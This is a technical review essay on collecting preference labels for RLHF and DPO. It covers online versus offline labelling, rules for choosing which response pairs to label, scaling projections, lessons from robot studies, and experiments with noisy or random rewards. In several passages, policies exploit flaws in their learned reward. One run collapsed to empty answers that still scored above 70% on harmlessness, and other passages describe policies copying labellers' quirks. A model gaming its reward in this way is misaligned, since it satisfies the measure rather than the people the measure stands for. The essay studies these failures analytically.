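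For every pair, each of the 100 members predicts the chance that one response wins. The labeller sees the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. The variance is 0.16 if half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, but only 0.0025 if half predict 55% and half predict 45%. The rule therefore avoids pairs for which every member predicts a chance close to 50%.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling it would teach the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." Part of the benefit may therefore come from not labelling near-duplicates, which a much simpler rule could also avoid.

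### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold figure compares the complete method with the offline baseline. All three alternatives did much better than the offline schedule, and online labels on chosen pairs gave the largest improvement. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and choosing pairs each bring very large gains, but they publish their win rates as curves and give no figure for the contribution of each change.

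The effect of choosing pairs is the easier one to isolate, because the two online schedules are otherwise almost the same. The effect of online labels is harder to separate, since the online method also trains the policy differently:

| Per batch of 64 labels | Offline | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses generated | 256 | 2,048 |
| Ordered pairs that train the policy | 128 | 512 |
| Pairs for policy training | Random | Labelled pair, plus high against low scores |
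| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes |

None of these differences requires new labels. The offline baseline could also use its frozen reward model to pick the best and worst of 16 responses, and train its policy with the nudge, which would make the comparison fairer. Asghari and colleagues tuned each method separately, so they may have found that these changes didn't help the offline schedule, but they don't report testing them.

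The simulated labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It chose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy. The same model then compared the final policies with the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. If the model has a flaw, such as a preference for long answers, a method that learns its preferences faster will also learn the flaw faster and get a higher win rate as a result. Asghari and colleagues report no results from people or from a second judge.

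Measuring a method by the labels it saves can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose offline training wins 70% of comparisons with 20,000 labels and 73% with 200,000. A method that wins 73% with 20,000 labels then needs a tenth of the data, but its win rate is only three points higher than that of offline training with the same number of labels. Still, collecting 180,000 fewer labels would save $18,000 to $126,000 at Skywork's annotation prices.

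### Testing the 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that their method will need one million labels to match an offline policy trained on one billion. To get this figure, they fit the following curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve passes through 50%, and b controls how quickly losses shrink. Two methods have the same win rate when (n/a)^b is the same for both. The two stated matches, 20,000 with 200,000 and one million with one billion, are enough to compare their exponents. Between the matches, the online method's labels grow by a factor of 50 and the offline method's by 5,000, so

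b(offline) / b(online) = log 50 / log 5,000 ≈ 0.46

This is a strong claim about offline training. It implies that if the online method needs ten times as many labels to halve its share of losses, the offline method needs about 150 times as many. The online method's gain in efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 2.3 with every doubling of its labels.

The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. The table keeps the observed match at 20,000 online labels and changes only the ratio of the exponents:

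| Offline exponent as a share of the online one | Offline labels needed to match one million online | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 3.5 billion | 3,500-fold |
| 0.46 | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 0.50 | 500 million | 500-fold |
| 0.60 | 136 million | 136-fold |
| 1.00 | 10 million | 10-fold |

The data are not enough to determine which row is right at one million labels. Each run used at most 200,000 labels, so the online curve has to be extrapolated to at least five times the observed range and the offline curve to at least 5,000 times.

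The shape of the curve is also doubtful. It rises towards a 100% win rate, but the starting model already answers some prompts correctly and briefly. Even a perfect policy can only tie on those prompts, winning half the time, so if they make up 10% of the total, its overall win rate is only 95%. The reward model's size may also limit the win rate. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, every learning curve appeared to level off, and they expected this for any reward model of fixed size.

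The tenfold gain was measured, though with a simulated labeller, while the 1,000-fold gain depends on a formula that nobody has tested at that scale.

### Choosing pairs while the language model stays fixed

The earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), gives a cleaner estimate of what choosing pairs can achieve. The researchers never updated the language model, so the gain could not come from better policy training. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two for a simulated labeller based on the larger Gemini Pro. An ensemble of ten small networks learned to score responses from the labeller's choices. To test a reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 new responses.

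They compared four rules:

- Passive selection takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann selection favours responses with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes its favourite response, then draws another network and takes its favourite. If the two favourites are the same, it draws again.

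Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the performance of passive selection with 30,000 labels using only about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that Infomax keeps selecting responses with uncertain scores even when they are clearly not among the best. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that at least one network scores highest among those available.

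The result is surprising given the 2026 study, where Asghari and colleagues use what is essentially infomax. A plausible explanation is that the candidates changed. In 2024, all 100 came from a model that never improved, and many were probably poor. The 2026 study used only 16, all from the current policy, so even the most disputed pair was likely to matter for what the policy did next. This would fit the robot experiments in which disagreement queries worked better on recent behaviour, but no experiment has compared the two rules in the 2026 setup.

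The tenfold figure from 2024 may also be too high, because the reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly that many in total, so it could keep reusing nearly all of them. By the time the passive method reached 30,000 labels, it had dropped about nine tenths of them from memory, although they had already influenced the reward model's weights. It might have done better with a larger memory.

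### When random pairs did as well or better

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule that Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) present in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The rule first selects the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain. From the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs that DPO's implicit scores predict will differ most in quality.

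The study trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using 625 steps per run. Several reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and the model that labelled a run also judged it. Every run used new labels on responses from the current policy, so the study is evidence about which pairs to label but is not evidence against labelling during training.

With GPT-5 models as labellers, random pairs won every comparison on harmlessness and general instructions. The figures are win rates against the starting policy, averaged over three runs:

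| Task | Labeller | Model | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

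With the other labellers, the results were mixed. The paper describes the benefit of choosing pairs as negligible, but its table suggests that choosing them sometimes did harm. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rule lowered performance by 19 points, far more than the variation between runs. On general instructions with GPT-5 or GPT-5-nano, the policy trained on chosen pairs did no better than the starting policy.

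The rule for choosing pairs seemed to prevent some collapses. The researchers also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, with a safety reward model called Beaver as the labeller, its average accuracy on these benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but stayed level when the rule chose the pairs. The fall had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, which is what a single collapsed run would produce.

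A win rate alone can mislead. In one collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The policy's win rate under Beaver was still above 70%, because an empty answer is harmless.

Choosing which pairs to label did not reliably prevent a loss of accuracy. On general instructions with a different labeller, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points of accuracy when trained on chosen pairs and gained 1.1 when trained on random ones. With only three runs per setting, one more or one fewer collapsed run can reverse the comparison.

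The researchers think choosing pairs adds little because modern models already know so much and their own responses are relevant. That may be part of the reason, but Asghari and colleagues also sampled from the current policy of a capable model and found a large benefit, so the small gain is due more to the particular rule used to choose pairs.

### Why a large predicted margin is a poor guide

Because a label that confirms a confident prediction hardly changes the model, Muldrew's rule depends on confident mistakes being common.

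In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's confident preference predictions are wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and selected pairs by predicted margin. The model's prediction was right for 63% of the pairs with the largest margin for each instruction. If that margin were three points, a correct prediction would produce a training step proportional to 0.05 and a wrong one a step proportional to 0.95, which averages 0.38 at 63% accuracy. A pair with no predicted margin always gives 0.50. This calculation ignores how much the two texts differ, but it shows that even an overconfident model can learn less from its most confident predictions.

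Their experiments supported this. Policies trained on the pairs with the smallest margins did better than those trained on random pairs, which in turn did better than those trained on the pairs with the largest margins. This held whether they selected among the pairs for each instruction or among instructions across the whole set. In one test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others made the policy significantly worse. Over three rounds of labelling, training on small-margin pairs kept improving the policy, while random pairs brought early gains that later reversed.

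Yang, Cui and colleagues also varied how many instructions they used in each round:

| Instructions in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, same labeller as in training | Win rate, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend spending more of the budget early, since a better first policy produces better responses for later rounds. The results in the table support avoiding a late start, but those for the other two schedules are too close to show which is better.

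Other researchers prefer different margins. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward, combined with broad coverage of different kinds of text. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two methods that select pairs with large predicted gaps in quality.

This advice is less contradictory if finding out what people prefer is treated separately from training the policy. A disputed pair is good for finding out what people prefer. A pair with an excellent response and a clearly worse one may be better for training the policy, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the winners matters most in DPO. DPO uses the same pair for both purposes. Asghari and colleagues can use different pairs because they have a reward model. They collect labels on the most disputed pair and also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

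### Choosing pairs by their effect on the model

A margin describes only the model's current prediction. Several methods instead estimate how much a label would change the model and whether the model has already learned the same thing from earlier labels.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) calculates a gradient for each response, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to raise that response's implicit score. It then takes the difference between the two gradients in each pair and prioritises pairs whose difference points in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. To keep the computation manageable, it calculates gradients for only a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and the method would otherwise favour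 them.

In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method chose 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. The method produced higher average rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers, with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Muldrew's rule did well with Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues think the rule helped in the first round, when many confident predictions were wrong, and stopped helping once the model improved.

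In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results, using only 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform more alike with larger models or very noisy data. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, argues that uniform selection is suboptimal when labels are scarce. Lin and colleagues tested that paper's algorithm at a disadvantage unrelated to which pairs it chose, because they generated new responses as the policy improved for their own method but not for this one.

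In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and then trained both on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other. Labels chosen to suit one model may therefore be less useful when teams reuse them for that model's successor.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, borrow a measure from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return by its variability. Before a person answers, a DPO update can take two sizes, one for each possible winner. Their method divides the average size by the standard deviation. If both answers are equally likely and the model gives the first response a probability p of winning, the ratio is

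1 / |2p − 1|

The size of the gradient cancels out. A pair at 55% scores 10 and a pair at 95% scores 1.1, so in practice this version also tends to select pairs with small margins. Belakaria and colleagues tested the method with real preference labels, but on stored responses. With labels on less than 18% of the pairs in two public datasets, it improved the win rate by up to 5% over the baseline.

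*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a pair's closeness to 50–50 and its novelty in one formula. The method treats the policy as a simple model on top of fixed features and chooses the pairs that most reduce uncertainty about the model's weights, which is called D-optimal design. A pair's value is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other, so a 50–50 pair counts about five times as much as a 95–5 pair with the same features. The value also falls if earlier pairs had similar features.

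The algorithm has two versions, ADPO and ADPO+. ADPO requests labels one at a time from a fixed pool of pairs, so it can save money on labelling. ADPO+ starts with a fully labelled dataset and uses all the labels to select a subset to train on, so it saves only computation. Results for ADPO+ are therefore not evidence that a project could have bought fewer labels. In theory, the error of both versions falls in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels.

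### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

Choosing which pairs to label doesn't require labelling during training. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate many responses to each prompt with the initial model, then send the most informative pairs to labellers in one batch. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the chosen pairs through the same matrix. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, their selection methods used labels more efficiently than common alternatives.

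Choosing which pairs to label from a pool of the initial model's responses could help a team that can't run a continuous system, because responses cost little to generate. But the pool contains only the initial model's responses, so this method keeps the main weakness of offline labels. The best choice of pairs can also depend on the preferences that the labels should reveal.

How pairs are sampled can also affect the speed of training. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that uniform sampling gives linear convergence, in which each step removes a constant fraction of the error. The paper's online sampler gives quadratic convergence, in which an error of 0.1 can fall to about 0.01 and then 0.0001. The proof assumes exact gradients, with no noise from a limited number of labels, so it applies to the number of training steps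 and not the number of labels needed.

### When selection time matters

*Random Is Hard to Beat* gives computing time as another reason to prefer random pairs. One cycle of selecting and training took 8.95 seconds with random pairs and 180.93 seconds with chosen ones, or 20.2 times as long. The ratio is large because a model supplied the labels almost instantly.

Human labellers are much slower. At ten seconds to five minutes per comparison, a cycle of 64 pairs, the batch size in that study, would take them between 11 minutes and more than five hours. An additional 172 seconds would add at most about a quarter to the labelling time, and could add less than 1%. Continuous collection also has other delays. In OpenAI's 2019 project, a label typically arrived half an hour after the response.

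The cost in money is even smaller. At $4 an hour, 172 seconds of processor time cost about $0.19, while 64 labels at Skywork's prices cost $6.40 to $44.80. Even with the cheapest labels, a selection rule would pay for itself if it saved 3% of them. Lin and colleagues make the same argument for their own method, which calculates gradients for 60 candidate pairs for every one it sends to a labeller. A rule that selects worse pairs than random selection is still not worth using, because those labels cost just as much.

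These experiments leave out the cost of human labour. Yang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every comparison as equally expensive, although some pairs are harder to judge. A rule that halves the number of labels saves no money if each remaining label takes twice as long. Measuring the actual saving would require paying people to label both random pairs and pairs selected by the rule, all from the current policy, and recording their time as well as their answers.

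## Which results from games and robots hold for language models

Much of the work on which preference labels to collect, and when, began with games and simulated robots. Some of its findings also hold for language models, but others depend on conditions that don't apply to language models.

### How the two settings differ

A robot has to carry out a new behaviour to show it to a person, which takes time and can be dangerous. Shin and colleagues point out that the alternative is a simulator accurate enough for people to judge the behaviour, and a policy trained in a simulator may still fail on a real machine. A language model only has to write another response. Asghari and colleagues generated 2,048 responses for every 64 labels. Labels are therefore the scarce resource for language models, so a method that mainly saves trials is less useful for them.

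A robot also has to learn what its actions do, since the effect of pushing a joint depends on weight and friction. When a language model picks a token, that token is simply added to the text, so there is no unknown effect to learn. There is also no need to join recorded fragments, because the model can write a complete response and a person can judge it whole. The drawback is that a single judgment covers hundreds of tokens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training on checkable answers, where the reward comes only at the end and every token gets equal credit.

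Most of the robot policies began with random movements, whereas a language model starts from pretraining, usually followed by supervised fine-tuning. Its first labels therefore compare fluent responses, and they are much more useful than labels on clips of an untrained Pong player. The KL penalty then keeps the model near its starting point.

These differences shrink when a language model works as an agent over many turns. A model searching the web can't predict what a page will contain, and an agent that deletes files can do lasting damage. Online reinforcement learning is also slow and expensive for such agents. In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), fifty training steps for a research agent with 8 billion parameters cost about $350 in search fees and took 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per step.

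Zhou and colleagues therefore trained their agent, OffSeeker, offline, as robot researchers often do. It first imitated 33,000 recorded runs, then trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of its own attempts, which a language model had scored. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, it scored 24.2 after imitation and 26.6 after DPO. Another agent of the same size, trained partly online, scored 31.8, but OffSeeker did better on three of the other five benchmarks. The two agents also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training. Online training had mixed results for other agents on BrowseComp-ZH, raising one agent's score from 28.3 to 44.1 and lowering another's from 15.7 to 15.1.

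### Verdicts on the main findings

| Finding from games and robots | For language models | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from the start of training invite exploitation | Holds, usually in a milder form | The policy starts from fluent text and stays closer to it |
| Disagreement queries save labels | Holds in simulations with suitable candidates | Large savings in two studies, but no test with paid labellers |
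| A few dozen or a few hundred labels suffice | Fails for general quality, may hold for one narrow fault | Reward models usually need thousands of comparisons |
| Recorded behaviour can teach new tasks | Rarely needed for single responses, open for agents | The model can write new responses itself |
| Simulated labellers predict results with people | Not established | People make systematic mistakes that a simulation may lack |
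| A learned reward may fail to train a new policy | Holds, for partly different reasons | The new model may write unlike the old one |
| Queries should match the current policy | Holds | Fresh responses match it automatically |
| Uninformative rewards can appear to work | Holds for some models in mathematics | Training can bring out abilities the model already has |

### Old labels and a changing policy

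Policies trained on early labels in Pong never tried to score. In language models, the same weakness appears as over-optimization, but how much it matters depends on the task. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, offline labels worked as well as online labels for style but worse for summaries.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces over-optimization to reward models trained only on the supervised model's responses. It argues that even unlimited labels for those responses may not lead to the best policy. It proposes retraining the reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble what the current policy writes. A response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the supervised model did counts ten times as much. The retrained reward model is more accurate on the current policy's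 responses, and the policy reaches a higher final reward without any new labels.

Reweighting old labels keeps them useful for longer, but it can't replace fresh ones. In the earlier three-response example, no labelled pair contained response C, so there was no label involving C to reweight. Large weights can also let a few labels, including any mistaken ones, dominate training.

### Matching questions to the current policy

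Disagreement queries have saved more labels in some language-model experiments than in games. Asghari and colleagues found a large benefit, whereas Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sometimes made performance worse. Part of the difference may be due to what Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment, where labellers are asked about behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

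Many robot algorithms are prone to it because new trials are expensive, so they store past experience and draw questions from it. QPA, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses random pairs from the most recent runs, usually the last ten. They compared it with disagreement queries over a longer history, on a simulated walking robot with a simulated labeller:

| Labels | Disagreement, longer history | QPA | True reward |
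| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |

QPA scored 3.3 times as high as the older method with 60 labels, but only 1.5 times as high with 150. The choice of questions explains only part of this advantage, because QPA also trained the policy more on recent experience and cut each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. Still, changing only the choice of questions improved performance considerably on three walking and running tasks. On a door-opening task with 3,000 labels, the full QPA method succeeded 84% of the time and the older method 80%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

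Hu and colleagues explain the benefit with an error bound. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by ε on average in situations the policy visits, and the estimate of future reward adds an error of α. The estimated value of the policy is then wrong by at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward error can count 100 times over. Errors in places the policy never visits don't enter the bound, although they start to matter once training moves the policy there. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, there are no future steps for the error to build up over, but accuracy still matters most on the responses the policy writes.

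Methods that collect labels only on current behaviour avoid this mismatch, as Hu and colleagues note. A language-model project also avoids it when it labels fresh responses from its current model, but not when it buys labels for a downloaded dataset. Old labels are still worth keeping. QPA trains its reward model on all of them, and Wolf and colleagues found that training on pooled labels worked better than training on the latest batch alone.

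### Why a robot can learn from so few labels

A maze with a single target may need very few labels. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, which is enough to locate one square on a 181-by-181 grid. It is much harder to define what makes a language model's answer helpful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

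Correcting a narrow fault can take far fewer labels. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports training a model of 0.6 billion parameters with DPO for less than five minutes, on 89 pairs labelled by an AI judge. The new version won 18 comparisons with the old one, lost 2 and tied 4. A measure of repetition, the fault that the judges mentioned most, fell from 0.114 to zero. The model could probably already write without repeating itself, so the labels only had to favour that behaviour. With just 24 comparisons, the win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 94%.

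### New tasks from recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues taught a policy to circle a maze by joining parts of recorded trips. Joining recorded parts has little use for single responses, because a team that wants a new kind of answer can have the model write some and label those. Stored text can also be a poor substitute for the model's own responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on responses from a much better policy still performed far worse than that policy.

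Recordings could be more valuable for agents. Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker mainly on web searches, but it also scored 13.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, compared with 12.4 for the rival trained partly online. This shows that offline training can carry over to other tasks. However, OffSeeker could learn by copying complete, successful runs by stronger models, whereas no recording in the maze showed a complete circuit.

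### Simulated and human labellers

In the games Christiano and colleagues used, results with the simulated labeller predicted results with people fairly well. The tasks had a known score, and people could usually see which clip was better.

Text has no such score, so the simulated labeller is usually another model that learned from human choices. Adding random mistakes to its labels is easy, and DPO tolerates them fairly well. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports what happened when researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels in existing datasets. The ranges below cover four experimental settings:

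| Labels reversed | DPO's win rate over the supervised model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72.2–85.4% |
| 20% | 64.6–80.4% |
| 40% | 54.5–69.8% |

Human labellers often make systematic mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copied sentences, and the policies learned to copy. A simulation whose labeller lacked that habit would have produced a different result. Simulations like those in the two 2026 studies of pair selection can help a team decide which methods to try, but they are a weak basis for deciding how many human labels to buy.

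### Reusing a reward model

McKinney and colleagues tested whether a learned reward can train a new policy by freezing the reward and using it to train a randomly initialised policy. In one experiment, they learned rewards for a simulated running robot from 2,000 comparisons, made by a simulated labeller over 50 rounds. They varied how long the original policy trained, from one million to eight million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and used each to train five new policies. When the original policy trained for longer, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

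The likely reason is that a well-trained robot mostly runs well, so few labels describe the clumsy movements with which a new policy begins. The reward model therefore gives the new policy poor guidance. Matching questions to the current policy makes the labels more useful for training that policy but less useful for training one that starts with different behavior.

In a second experiment, on a grid with two rooms, a single reward network sometimes gave high scores to places that the labels hardly covered, and some new policies got almost no true reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. In a simpler grid, longer training of the original policy did not harm the new ones, so the effect depends on the task.

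A new language model doesn't begin with random text, which makes the first of these failures less likely. A more likely problem is that the new model already does what the old reward model learned to reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy tends to write. If V is the average variance of those scores at the start, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

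V^(−1/3)

Suppose a reward model gives polite answers 1 and rude answers 0. A policy that is polite half the time has a score variance of 0.25. For a successor that is polite 99.9% of the time, the variance is about 0.001, and the lower limit on training time is 6.3 times as high. The successor's answers may differ in accuracy, but this reward model scores only politeness. The same reward model can therefore be effective for training one policy and barely improve another. Part of the theory uses a simplified policy, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

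In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models and reached a similar practical conclusion. Scores on their benchmark were a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. For RLHF, however, they recommend a reward model from the same lineage as the policy, because results can otherwise get significantly worse, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best choice.

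A team can reuse old labels to train a new reward model from its latest language model. Existing pairs clearly retain some value. A Skywork reward model trained on a large reused collection, with extra checking, had the highest score (84.1) in the results that Malik and colleagues published. But that score measures how well the model judges responses, not how well a policy trained with it performs. Lin and colleagues found that the best preference dataset for one copy of Gemma-2B was the worst for another. A direct test would compare a new language model trained on its predecessor's labels with one trained on the same number of labels for its own responses.

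### When the reward contains no information

On some robot benchmarks, a reward of zero worked almost as well as the true reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something similar in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, with GRPO. They then replaced the reward for correct answers with less informative ones and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

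| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| An answer matching a known wrong one | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the less informative rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model's training data.

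One explanation is that training strengthened Qwen's useful habit of writing computer code in its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, Qwen used code in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the answers without code, for an overall accuracy of 49.4%. After training with uninformative rewards, it used code at least about 90% of the time. At the original accuracies, using code in every answer would have raised the score by only 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most slightly more than half of the gain from random rewards, unless the answers with and without code also became more accurate.

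In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a limit in GRPO on how much a token's probability can rise in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to write. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues dispute this. They calculate that the limit has too small an effect to teach the model anything useful, and report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest instead that a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports gains with the limit switched off, but it rewarded answers for their form, not at random.

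Others suspect that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced reliable gains for Qwen.

The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than standard evaluations did. Small changes in testing can change scores a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%,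 a bigger gain than the coin toss produced.

But memorised test answers can't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo-2. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had also begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Both then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The runs varied widely, and the best rose from 13.5% to 57%, so the most striking results are not typical. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unresolved.

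These experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, so they don't show that random preference labels would improve a chatbot. But they are a good reason to check. The equivalent control for DPO is to choose the winner of each pair by coin toss. If d is the winner's implicit score minus the loser's, the average loss for a pair becomes

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The average loss is lowest at d = 0, where training starts. With enough random labels, DPO should therefore learn no preference between the responses. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as first training the model to imitate good stored text. The test with 40% of labels reversed comes close to this control, but those labels still carried some information. A control for GRPO needs a random reward, because a constant reward produces no update.

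A random-label control needs another training run but no new human labels. It is most useful when a study reports a large improvement from very few labels or tests only one family of models.
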